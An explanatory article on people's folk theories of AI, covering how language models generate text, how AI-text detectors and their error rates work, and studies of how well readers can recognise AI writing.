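# Practitioners' folk theories of AI: how they form and how they mislead decisions

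## Folk theories, language models and AI detectors

Folk theories of AI are the informal, often unspoken explanations of how AI systems work that people rely on when they use them. Examples include a teacher's belief that an AI detector's score proves cheating and a journalist's belief that a chatbot will copy a sentence exactly. Since ChatGPT made language models an everyday tool at the end of 2022, such beliefs have guided decisions about grades, publication, hiring and advertising. Many are partly right, which is one reason they last.

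In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a published article. The story included quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the story, explained the error in a statement that Aftermath reproduced in *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. An AI tool had refused to process Shambaugh's blog post, so Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, which went into his notes and then into the article as Shambaugh's own words. He was ill and in a hurry, he wrote, and did not check the quotations against the post. Ars Technica retracted the story and, in its *Editor's Note* (2026), called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". It later dismissed Edwards,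 as Futurism reported in *Drawing Lines*.

As a reporter on AI, Edwards knew that chatbots invent things, and he never claimed that they quote faithfully. Yet during one task he acted as if the output were verbatim. People's working beliefs are often visible only in what they do and don't do.

### What a folk theory is

The anthropologist Willett Kempton gave an early definition of folk theories in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). Kempton used "folk" for theories that a social group shares and that its members learn from everyday experience or from each other. He called these beliefs theories because they apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour.

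Kempton's example was the household thermostat. Some people think it senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off, a theory heating engineers consider simplified but essentially correct. Others think the dial works like a valve, so that a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a car's accelerator and said he might turn it up high to warm a cold house quickly. If the furnace runs at a single speed, however, the room reaches 68 degrees no sooner with the dial at 85. Kempton still thought the valve theory could serve people well from day to day, and warned that the engineers' idea of correctness might be the wrong test for a theory people use to run a house.

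Researchers began applying the idea to social media after companies started choosing what each user sees by unpublished methods. Eslami and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their own News Feed. At the outset, 62 per cent did not know that an algorithm was involved, according to Ridley, in *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*. The interviews revealed ten folk theories, which Quartz listed in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*. Some participants thought the feed favours friends they interact with a lot. Others thought that a photo reduces a post's reach, or that Facebook picks posts at random. Participants planned around these theories, but when asked how they would take control of their feeds, they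 drew on only two of the ten, and eight people could think of nothing to do.

Later studies have often taken their definition from *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), which defines a folk theory as an intuitive, informal theory that people use to explain the outcomes or consequences of a technological system and that guides how they react to it. The definition deliberately does not require a theory to describe a mechanism, a requirement that would have excluded most of the theories the study found. The researchers analyzed 102,827 tweets from February 2016, when users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter against a false report that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline. Fewer than a quarter of the tweets expressed any theory of the algorithm. More than two thirds of those theories were what the paper calls abstract, treating the algorithm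 simply as an outside force that would change things, usually for the worse. The rest were operational, naming some criterion for choosing posts, such as popularity or whatever Twitter wanted people to see. Tweets with a more specific theory also tended to make a more specific complaint.

### Folk theories and predictive mental models

Ridley uses "folk theory" and "mental model" interchangeably. Other researchers reserve "mental model" for an understanding of a system that lets someone predict what it would do if the input changed. "Algorithms ruin everything" is a folk theory that doesn't allow such predictions.

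Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict an algorithm's rankings. Each of 1,250 participants studied a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would place higher. Participants averaged 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, when the ranking followed a single idea that came readily to mind and that they applied in the same way as the algorithm. When any of these three conditions failed, they averaged 54 per cent. The complexity of the software mattered little. People could predict a ranking based on how factual the large language model GPT-4o judged each post to sound, but they were close to chance when the ranking used a simple count of first-person pronouns.

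About 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more with an explanation that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman always put the shorter post on top and scored 87 per cent, although the algorithm ranked posts by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Predicting well is therefore weak evidence that a theory is true, and someone whose theory rests on a coincidence gets no warning when the coincidence ends. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, points to the same danger on social media, where a company can change its system overnight and make a useful theory misleading. Beliefs about AI writing are more exposed to this danger than most, since companies replace or adjust their models every few months.

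### Experts hold them, and most contain some truth

The definition of a folk theory doesn't exclude well-informed people, and Bill held the valve theory despite his education. In *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020) studied music listeners in Costa Rica, most of whom had a higher education. Some pictured Spotify as a little buddy who watches them to recommend songs, some as a machine they had to train, and some held both views. Scientists also hold folk theories about their own field. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, Rip (2006) describes researchers and policymakers who drew a general rule about public resistance from the dispute over genetically modified food and used it to steer nanotechnology.

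The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes a mode of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication, so one researcher can hold both an informal and a technical account of AI. In Lin's account, a slogan such as "autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" describes a real feature of the technology and often begins as a careful argument with a limited scope. For example, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of these models, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. When people repeat the phrase without the argument, a true statement about one feature becomes a false statement about the whole technology.

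One of Lin's examples is the Association for Psychological Science's policy for authors, which warns that some models have information only from before a certain date and so present an incomplete picture. This is true of a model on its own, but not necessarily of a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Understanding the difference requires a rough idea of how these systems produce text.

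### How a language model writes

A language model is a system that developers train on very large amounts of text and that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights.

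In use, the model calculates a probability for every token that might follow the text so far. If a story about a school trip has reached the words "The museum was", the model might give "closed" 40 per cent, "crowded" 25 per cent and "open" 10 per cent (these figures are invented), with thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. A separate rule then selects one token. It can always take the most probable, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "crowded" comes up about one time in four. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The selected token is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer version.

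This is why the same prompt gives different answers. If one run continues with "closed" and another with "crowded", the probabilities of all later words change too, and the two stories diverge. Lin distinguishes the range of continuations a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. A teacher who enters an essay question into a chatbot to compare the result with a student's essay sees only one of a vast number of possible answers.

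The procedure also explains why an ordinary paragraph from a chatbot usually has no source to find. The model does not contain a library of the documents it learned from. Its weights are a compressed and imperfect trace of them, and most of what it writes recombines patterns from many texts. Models can, however, reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, which raises concerns about copyright and privacy.

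Quotations are unreliable for the same reason. In the Ars Technica case, ChatGPT's input included the blog post, so the model could well have repeated a sentence exactly. But it generated the answer token by token, and that process does not distinguish copying a sentence from rewording it. The model generates quotation marks the same way, so they do not guarantee that the words inside them are exact.

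### The model and the finished product

Hardly anyone outside the industry uses a model straight out of its main training. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings from human judges. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, contrary to the popular picture of a polite filter on top of a neutral core. The company then builds the model into a product with standing instructions that the user does not see, and often adds web search, other software tools, safety filters and some form of memory.

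Information that a chatbot "remembers" may be in the model's weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use, or in its context, which is limited in size and holds the conversation and any documents the model takes in for the current answer. The product may also store information separately, in logs, user profiles or a document collection, and copy parts of it into the context when they seem relevant. So "the AI remembers me" can be true of one chatbot and false of another built on the same model, and whether it is true can change when a user alters a setting.

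The additions greatly change what the system can do. Lin reports that adding search results to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 33 to 49 per cent on FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts. Lin also attributes the familiar bland assistant voice largely to product choices, such as cautious sampling and uniform instructions, so someone who has learned to recognise "AI writing" may have learned to recognise the default settings of one or two chatbots.

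### How AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, or how much of it, using only the text itself. The first went on the market in January 2023, according to guidance from CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, and dozens now exist. Many combine two methods.

One method measures how predictable the wording is. The detector runs the text through a language model and checks how probable the model rated each token, given the tokens before it. Machine-written text tends to consist of tokens that a model rates as likely, because a model selected them on that basis, while people more often choose words that the model rates as unlikely. The method can therefore mistake human writing for machine writing when the author uses common, regular phrases, whether by habit or because the kind of writing demands them. CELT mentions boilerplate,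 descriptions of methods and definitions of established concepts as places where a human author runs a higher risk of a false accusation. Developers have also trained language models on mostly human writing, with the aim of resembling it.

The other method trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items into categories. DeVito and colleagues did this with their tweets. Human coders labelled 10,050 of them, and the software learned which words and word pairs went with which label, then sorted the remaining 92,777. When the researchers tested their classifiers against the coders' labels, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Detector makers use the same method with "human" and "AI" as the labels. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody would think to specify, but it depends on its examples. CELT warns that detectors may be less reliable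 on unusual genres, and that each new or updated model changes the patterns they need to catch.

Neither method works like plagiarism checking, though the products look alike on screen, with an overall figure and a line-by-line breakdown. A plagiarism checker searches a collection of existing documents for matching passages, so a teacher can open the source, compare the two texts and decide whether the student copied. A detector gives only an estimate, which nobody can check by looking at the highlighted lines. It cannot show how someone used AI either, since a paragraph written entirely by a chatbot and one that a student drafted and a chatbot tidied may both receive a high score. CELT also warns about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, which can affect people who know the tool's limits well.

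### Flags, thresholds and kinds of error

A detector score is the number that an AI detector returns. In some products it is an estimate of the share of the text that a model wrote; in others it is a level of confidence that a model wrote the text. A score of 60 per cent therefore means different things in different products. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A score above the threshold is called a flag.

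Checking whether a flag is correct requires ground truth, which is certain knowledge of who or what wrote the text. Researchers can get it by generating some texts themselves and collecting others written before language models were in use. A teacher or editor with a single doubtful text normally lacks it. CELT considers direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI during an assessment. When a person wrote a text and a model then edited or translated it, even knowing its full history may not settle whether to label it human or AI.

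Two rates describe how well a detector performs on texts whose origin is known. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI-written text. Lowering the threshold does the reverse, so either rate alone reveals little about performance. CELT interprets the research as showing that detectors usually miss AI-written text more often than they wrongly flag human-written text.

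The base rate is the share of the examined texts that are AI-written. It doesn't depend on the detector, but it strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In a class where half the students used a chatbot, most flags from a reasonably good detector will be right. If almost nobody used one, a large part of the flags from the same detector at the same threshold, sometimes most of them, will fall on students who wrote their own work.

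## How working beliefs about AI form and spread

Few people learn about thresholds and base rates before they first use an AI-text detector. Suppose a teacher runs an essay through one and gets a score of 80 per cent. The screen looks like a plagiarism checker's, so the teacher assumes the software has found something in the essay. A colleague mentions that the tool caught two students last term, and the vendor's website advertises a very low error rate. The teacher now takes any score of 80 or more to mean cheating.

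The teacher is hypothetical, but researchers have documented each step: a puzzling output, an analogy with a familiar tool, confirmation from other people or the vendor, and a rule of thumb. Most of their evidence comes from students and members of the public, not from people at work.

### Analogies with familiar tools

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) reports on focus groups with laypeople about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants built their theories by comparing chatbots with familiar objects, interpreting terms such as "machine learning", and drawing conclusions from their own conversations with a chatbot. Those theories then shaped how they used chatbots. Even an accurate term can mislead. For example, "machine learning" might suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation, although its weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

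Many people seem to think a chatbot works like a search engine. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses a poll of 2,301 American adults, conducted by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a question, 45 per cent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" and 21 per cent chose a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 per cent chose the most accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next. In the interview study *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023), eight participants described ChatGPT as a super searcher, with separate parts for understanding the question, gathering information and writing the reply. Only participants with technical backgrounds described a single trained model generating the answer.

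The search analogy is more accurate now that many chatbots search the web. But the model still writes the answer, so a reference or quotation may not match any source.

An analogy also brings expectations. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine expects to find a source behind each sentence. Someone who thinks of an AI detector as a plagiarism checker treats the highlighted lines as evidence, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a colleague expects it to explain its own work. People may use the colleague analogy because they have no other words. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and used human terms such as "thinking" instead.

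In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) measured how people's metaphors for AI relate to their trust in it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". The 11,790 usable answers contained 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. The data cannot show whether metaphors create trust or people who already trust AI choose friendlier ones.

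### Observation and confirmation

The most detailed account of how people assemble a folk theory comes from research on social media. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students, about how Facebook, Instagram or Twitter decides who sees their posts. During each interview, the researcher wrote every factor the participant mentioned on a separate card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform works. The researcher then offered more cards, with factors from earlier research, which the participant could add or leave out.

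About 89 per cent of the participants drew on what they had seen on the platform. They noticed whose posts kept appearing and what happened after they liked something. One had seen a button for hiding similar content and concluded that the platform must take content into account. Half combined such observations with information from outside sources such as friends, partners or magazines. All those who relied only on observation had above-average web skills, while all those who relied only on outside information had below-average skills.

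One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments influence the Facebook feed. Years later her boyfriend told her that Facebook filters posts by how often you like someone's posts, and she took this as confirmation of her own observation. But he had got the idea from a Reddit post, and she had no way of knowing what that post was based on.

A rule of thumb can also seem confirmed because it works. Another participant, a student from India, noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags. The student began using them, got more attention from friends at home, and came to believe that hashtags were the main factor in who sees a post. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" for its purpose, whether or not it is technically correct.

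Most participants changed their minds fairly easily. The researchers classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer questioned it. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations and to build long chains of inference on them. Some participants may have added a card out of politeness when a researcher handed it to them, so the count of 17 malleable theories may be too high. The sample was also small and young, and no participant was defending a professional decision.

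### Vendors, news coverage and viral posts

Vendors often supply a number that shapes what users believe about a tool. When the plagiarism-software company Turnitin launched its AI detector in April 2023, it reported a false positive rate of about 1 per cent (Anh Do, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). Within weeks it added an asterisk to scores below 20 per cent, because false positives were more common at those scores (Campus Technology, *Turnitin*, 2023). A teacher who remembers only the 1 per cent figure will trust a low score too much.

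An employer's purchase can look like an endorsement too. The California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, according to a CalMatters story republished by Undark (2025). A lecturer who finds the detector next to the university's plagiarism checker has some reason to assume somebody has tested it.

News coverage shapes the general picture of what AI can do. *Ask Me Anything!* (Bareis, 2026) traces the hype around ChatGPT through company websites, interviews and blog posts by prominent technology figures, and articles in *The New York Times*. *Exploring AI identity* (Tandoc, Seet and colleagues) analysed 336 articles from three Singapore news sites and found that they tended to focus on benefits and advances. According to research cited by Lin, more coverage centred on danger after ChatGPT's release, and more described AI in human terms. These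 studies analyse coverage and do not show what readers went on to believe. However, there is some experimental evidence that presentation affects beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the companion version changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

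Viral posts supply individual cases that can shape beliefs about AI. In April 2026 a mother wrote on social media that Turnitin had given her son's essay a score of 80 per cent although she had watched him write every word. The post had 49,000 views by the time *AI Detectors Get It Wrong 30% of the Time*, an article on a website that sells AI courses, opened with it. If her account is accurate, it shows that a serious error can happen, but not how often, and students who were correctly flagged have little reason to post about it. The article also repeats "a common community-cited summary" that detectors misjudge 10 to 30 per cent of human writing, but cites no study for it.

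### What training teachers have had

Training could correct these impressions, but it has reached teachers slowly. In October 2024 almost 60 per cent of American schoolteachers told the EdWeek Research Center that they had received no training on AI. By the winter of 2025-26 that share had fallen to 42 per cent, but only 9 per cent had ongoing training (Heubeck, 2026, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*). Many schools begin training with ways to save time, such as planning lessons or writing emails to parents, and some go no further. In a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, 34 per cent had received no guidance on AI and 48 per cent had received only informal guidance (Education Week, 2026).

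According to K-12 Dive, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 43 per cent regularly used an AI detector and another 27 per cent had tried one. Only 18 per cent had received training on how to detect AI-written work, and 15 per cent on how to respond to a suspicion. At least a quarter of the teachers were therefore using detectors regularly without any training from their school on detection. Both topics were among the three that teachers most wanted training to cover.

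Training does not always change what a teacher does. Prince George's County Public Schools in Maryland advises its staff not to rely on AI detectors. One of its teachers used one anyway and suspected a student, according to an NPR story that AI in Higher Ed (2025) republished. The teacher dropped the suspicion after a meeting.

Surveys of use and training don't show what teachers think a detector's score means. Interviews suggest that many trust their own judgement more than software. In *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators said they relied on intuition to recognise AI use and three said they used detectors, including one who did both. Some had avoided detectors because they knew the tools make mistakes. But intuition also rests on the folk theory that AI writing has a recognisable style.

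The teacher surveys' findings cannot be generalised to journalists, recruiters or marketers, who work under different rules and pressures. The nearest evidence about these groups is indirect. In Mishra's analysis, white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar and service workers to know that "hallucination" means a chatbot making things up, but only 51 per cent of the whole sample knew this.

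### Why experience often fails to correct a belief

Using chatbots regularly does not seem to teach people how they work. In the 2025 poll, 27 per cent of regular users knew how a chatbot produces an answer, about the same as in the whole sample, and 44 per cent chose the database answer. Users were no more likely than non-users to know about hallucinations.

AI tools can easily make a good first impression. A few natural-sounding replies can be enough to shape beliefs about a chatbot, according to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*. Testing an AI detector once is no more informative. Many cautious teachers would start with an essay of their own, but a detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still clear that essay nine times out of ten. It would clear five of the teacher's essays in a row almost 60 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.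 The teacher's prose may also be very different from that of a fifteen-year-old or someone writing in a second language.

The larger problem is that users seldom learn who wrote the text. When a detector flags an essay, the teacher may ask the student, but a denial settles little because students who used a chatbot may deny it too. A confession confirms the flag, and nobody complains when the detector misses an AI-written essay. The clearest feedback a teacher receives therefore tends to support the detector, even if it makes many mistakes. A recruiter who rejects an application for sounding like ChatGPT gets even less feedback, because the applicant never learns the reason and the recruiter never learns who wrote the application. By contrast, people in the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues could improve because they saw the right answers while they practised.

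*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most users of generative AI remembered a good experience with it, and most did not remember a bad one. A similar lack of feedback may explain this, because users who don't check an invented fact have no reason to remember it as a bad experience.

A rule of thumb about AI affects what evidence a person collects. DeVito and colleagues describe a loop in which people act on a theory, then use the results to revise it. A teacher who runs only suspicious essays through an AI detector will never see how it scores the work of trusted students.

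### An estimate that became a count

Beliefs about detectors also spread through figures that people repeat without the conditions attached to them. In February 2026 Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors from the vice provost, Bill Davis (2026), gave three reasons, including the risk of wrong flags. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 pieces of student work at the university in autumn 2024. Davis wrote that even if the false positive rate was only 1 per cent, the detector had "likely" flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly.

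This is an estimate, because the university could not count the wrong flags without knowing which flagged texts were human-written. The calculation also treats all 148,547 submissions as human-written, although the false positive rate applies only to human-written texts. If 15 per cent were AI-written, the remaining 126,265 would produce about 1,263 wrong flags. The uncertainty about the rate matters more. Davis put Turnitin's claim at 1 to 2 per cent, citing a law library's online guide, and noted that other studies had found higher rates. At 2 per cent, the same 126,265 texts would produce about 2,525 wrong flags.

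*AI Detectors Get It Wrong 30% of the Time* presents an estimate as a count. It reports that Washington State ended its contract "after 1,485 false positives in a single semester", but that figure was calculated by assuming a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The article advises teachers to put the figure to their administrators and ask, "What's our number?" It also calls a 10 per cent error rate the floor and Washington State's experience the ceiling, although the rate assumed for Washington State is the lower of the two.

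The article also changed the memo's wording. It quotes the university as warning that suspicion "[from detector]" is not enough for punishment, which limits the warning to software. Davis's actual sentence concerned any suspicion of AI use, including teachers' own hunches, and came straight after a remark that even human experts wrongly identify 4 per cent or more of human texts as AI-written.

### An old error rate in new articles

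The other figure comes from a real test in 2023, when Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written, or about 56 each. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The same detectors did far better on essays by American pupils.

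The finding fits the way detectors measure predictability, since careful writers in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and repeat sentence structures, as Do points out. It is a good reason to check any current detector for the same bias. But the 61 per cent figure comes from testing seven products from the first year of the market on one small set of exam essays, so measuring how today's detectors perform requires new tests.

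Articles published in 2026 often omit details of the studies they cite. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, wrote that detectors falsely flagged non-native writing as AI-generated at an average rate of 61.3 per cent, but gave neither the year nor the number of essays. Intelligibberish's *AI in Education* (2026) attributed the same figure to "a 2026 analysis". Anh Do, who runs an education technology company, gave the number of detectors and essays, but not the year, in a post for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The post was otherwise careful, citing a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which the detector made no false accusations and concluding that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors.

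Goldbach (2026) repeated the 61 per cent figure in a November *Newsweek* article, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, and credited it to HEPI. He dropped the contrary study and the conclusion about accuracy figures. His company sells software that documents how students write, so he benefits commercially if detectors are weak, just as Turnitin benefits if they are strong. A *Newsweek* reader would reasonably conclude that a think tank had recently tested the leading detectors and found that they fail most non-native writers.

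The belief that detectors do not work can therefore spread in the same way as the belief that they are proof. In May 2023 Campus Technology reported in a headline that 3.5 per cent of 38 million submissions "had at least 80% AI-written text". The figures came from Turnitin's detector scores, but the headline presented them as a fact about who wrote the essays, much as the course seller's article presented an estimate as a count of wrong flags. People can use the vendor's 1 per cent figure to support either belief. One person multiplies it by a university's submissions and gets more than a thousand false accusations, while another takes it to mean that a flagged student is 99 per cent certain to have cheated.

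Neither belief helps much with an actual essay. An educator in *Don't Forget the Teachers* recalled a colleague who did not know what to do about a student whose work a detector had rated 98 per cent AI-generated. The student said she had not used AI and had written it in Chinese. If she then put it through a translation tool, she may have been telling the truth as she understood it, and the detector may have correctly flagged the English as machine-produced.

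## Judging by eye whether a text is AI-written

Many teachers and editors believe they can recognise AI writing. The belief has some basis, because chatbots have habits of style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write newspaper and magazine articles, and about two thirds of the articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. They also found five readers who recognised AI-written articles very reliably, though only one of the five had noticed the names. Most people do little better than chance on such tests.

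### How well most readers do

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) report six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and others from language models adapted to the task. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or a model had written the text 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Neither paying them for right answers nor telling them after each text whether they had been right improved their accuracy.

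Participants still agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing, so they must have relied on some of the same cues. The researchers checked which features of the texts predicted participants' verdicts, and whether those features also predicted if a person or an AI had written them.

| Feature of the text | What readers inferred | What was true of these texts |
|---|---|---|
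| Nonsensical content | AI | More common in AI texts |
| Repetition | AI | More common in AI texts |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | More common in human texts |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | AI | More common in human texts |
| "I" and "my", mentions of family | Human | No clear difference |

A separate group of 1,300 people marked which texts were nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without guessing the author. The researchers then counted a text as AI-written if at least one in three raters had called it nonsensical or repetitive, and this rule was right 58.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary readers could therefore see some useful differences, but when they had to name the author, their theories about how machines write led them to rely on worse cues. The researchers also selected AI-written profiles with the features that people associate with human authors. Participants judged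 66 per cent of these to be human, compared with 52 per cent of the profiles that people had written.

These results are about models of GPT-3's generation. The two cues that worked were nonsense and repetition, which later models largely avoid, so readers today probably have fewer useful cues.

Tests with newer models have mostly had similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated whether news texts were written by a person or a model, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the human texts and those from six models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of the AI-written academic texts and 64 per cent of the human ones. Knowing the subject may not help either. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) found that people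 who had lived with diabetes or back pain were no better than others at telling who wrote advice about their condition. Brief training made no difference. Results vary with the material. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues found that people judged written answers to questionnaires correctly 76 per cent of the time.

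AI-assisted text, which now makes up much of what people read at work, may be even harder to identify. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested posts that language models had altered. Readers correctly identified 67.3 per cent of the human-written posts but only 43.0 per cent of the altered ones, because they usually assumed that a person had written the post. This assumption protects most human writers from suspicion, but readers still judged 5.1 per cent of the human-written posts to be "definitely AI".

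### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each of 60 articles was AI-written. Half came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the five did not use chatbots, or did not use them for writing. They labelled 57 per cent of the AI-written articles as AI, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got nearly every article right. The researchers then recruited four more people with working habits similar to the fifth reader's, and all of them did about as well.

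These five expert readers then judged four more batches of 60 articles, making 300 in all, half of them AI-written. In the later batches, the AI articles came from other models, or the researchers had tried to disguise them. The readers' majority vote missed one AI-written article and wrongly flagged no human-written ones. Individually, they were right about 79 to 96 per cent of the articles and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 12 per cent of the human-written ones.

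The weaker individual results show how a good reader can fail. One expert, who relied heavily on typical chatbot vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author. This caused no trouble until the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that wrote more informally. The reader then caught only 17 per cent of the AI articles, and none after the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid the usual signs. The majority vote stayed accurate because the five experts relied on different clues and seldom made the same mistake.

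So some people who say "I can tell" are right, but the researchers recruited four of these five because they resembled the first person who succeeded. All five read professionally edited American journalism and wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict. The study did not test student writing, and a teacher with forty essays to mark by Monday works under very different conditions. Pangram was the only automatic detector in the study that matched the five readers' majority vote, although the best chatbots now do as well as detectors of that kind, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text*.

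### Practice with feedback

The expert readers had taught themselves over months of daily work. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether people learn faster if someone tells them when they are wrong. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same Czech text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly selected group saw the right answer after every pair, and the rest saw only their overall results at the end.

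Participants without feedback were right 55.4 per cent of the time. Those with feedback averaged 65.1 per cent over the whole session and improved as it went on. The two groups were about equally confident, at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 7. Without feedback, higher confidence went with more mistakes, and participants who gave the maximum rating were right less than half the time. With feedback, participants who felt very sure were usually right.

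The researchers' analysis suggests why certainty often accompanied wrong answers. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and those without feedback also seemed to expect AI text to be static, with many nouns and few verbs. A pair that fitted these expectations felt easy to judge, even when the expectations were wrong. Several people without feedback were wrong almost every time, which would happen if they kept applying a mistaken rule. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong this consistently, presumably because they dropped such rules early on.

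A score of 65 per cent still means about one mistake in every three pairs, and pairs are easier than real life because participants knew that exactly one of the two passages was AI-written. They also practised on a single model. It is unclear why feedback helped here but not in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, though the patterns of one model with standard settings may be easier to learn than those of several customised ones. How often people used AI made no difference in the Czech study, but it measured how often they worked with AI in general, which may matter less than whether they write with it.

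### Why lists of signs mislead

A list of signs of AI writing seems to offer a quick way to learn what expert readers know. Common signs include em dashes, the word "delve" and points grouped in threes. Most began as accurate observations, and the best evidence for some comes from research on word frequencies.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they used the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how many abstracts would have contained it in 2024 without chatbots. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The researchers found 379 style words with unusual increases, and estimated from groups of them that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts. They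 warned that the method works only on the whole collection and cannot identify individual AI-processed abstracts.

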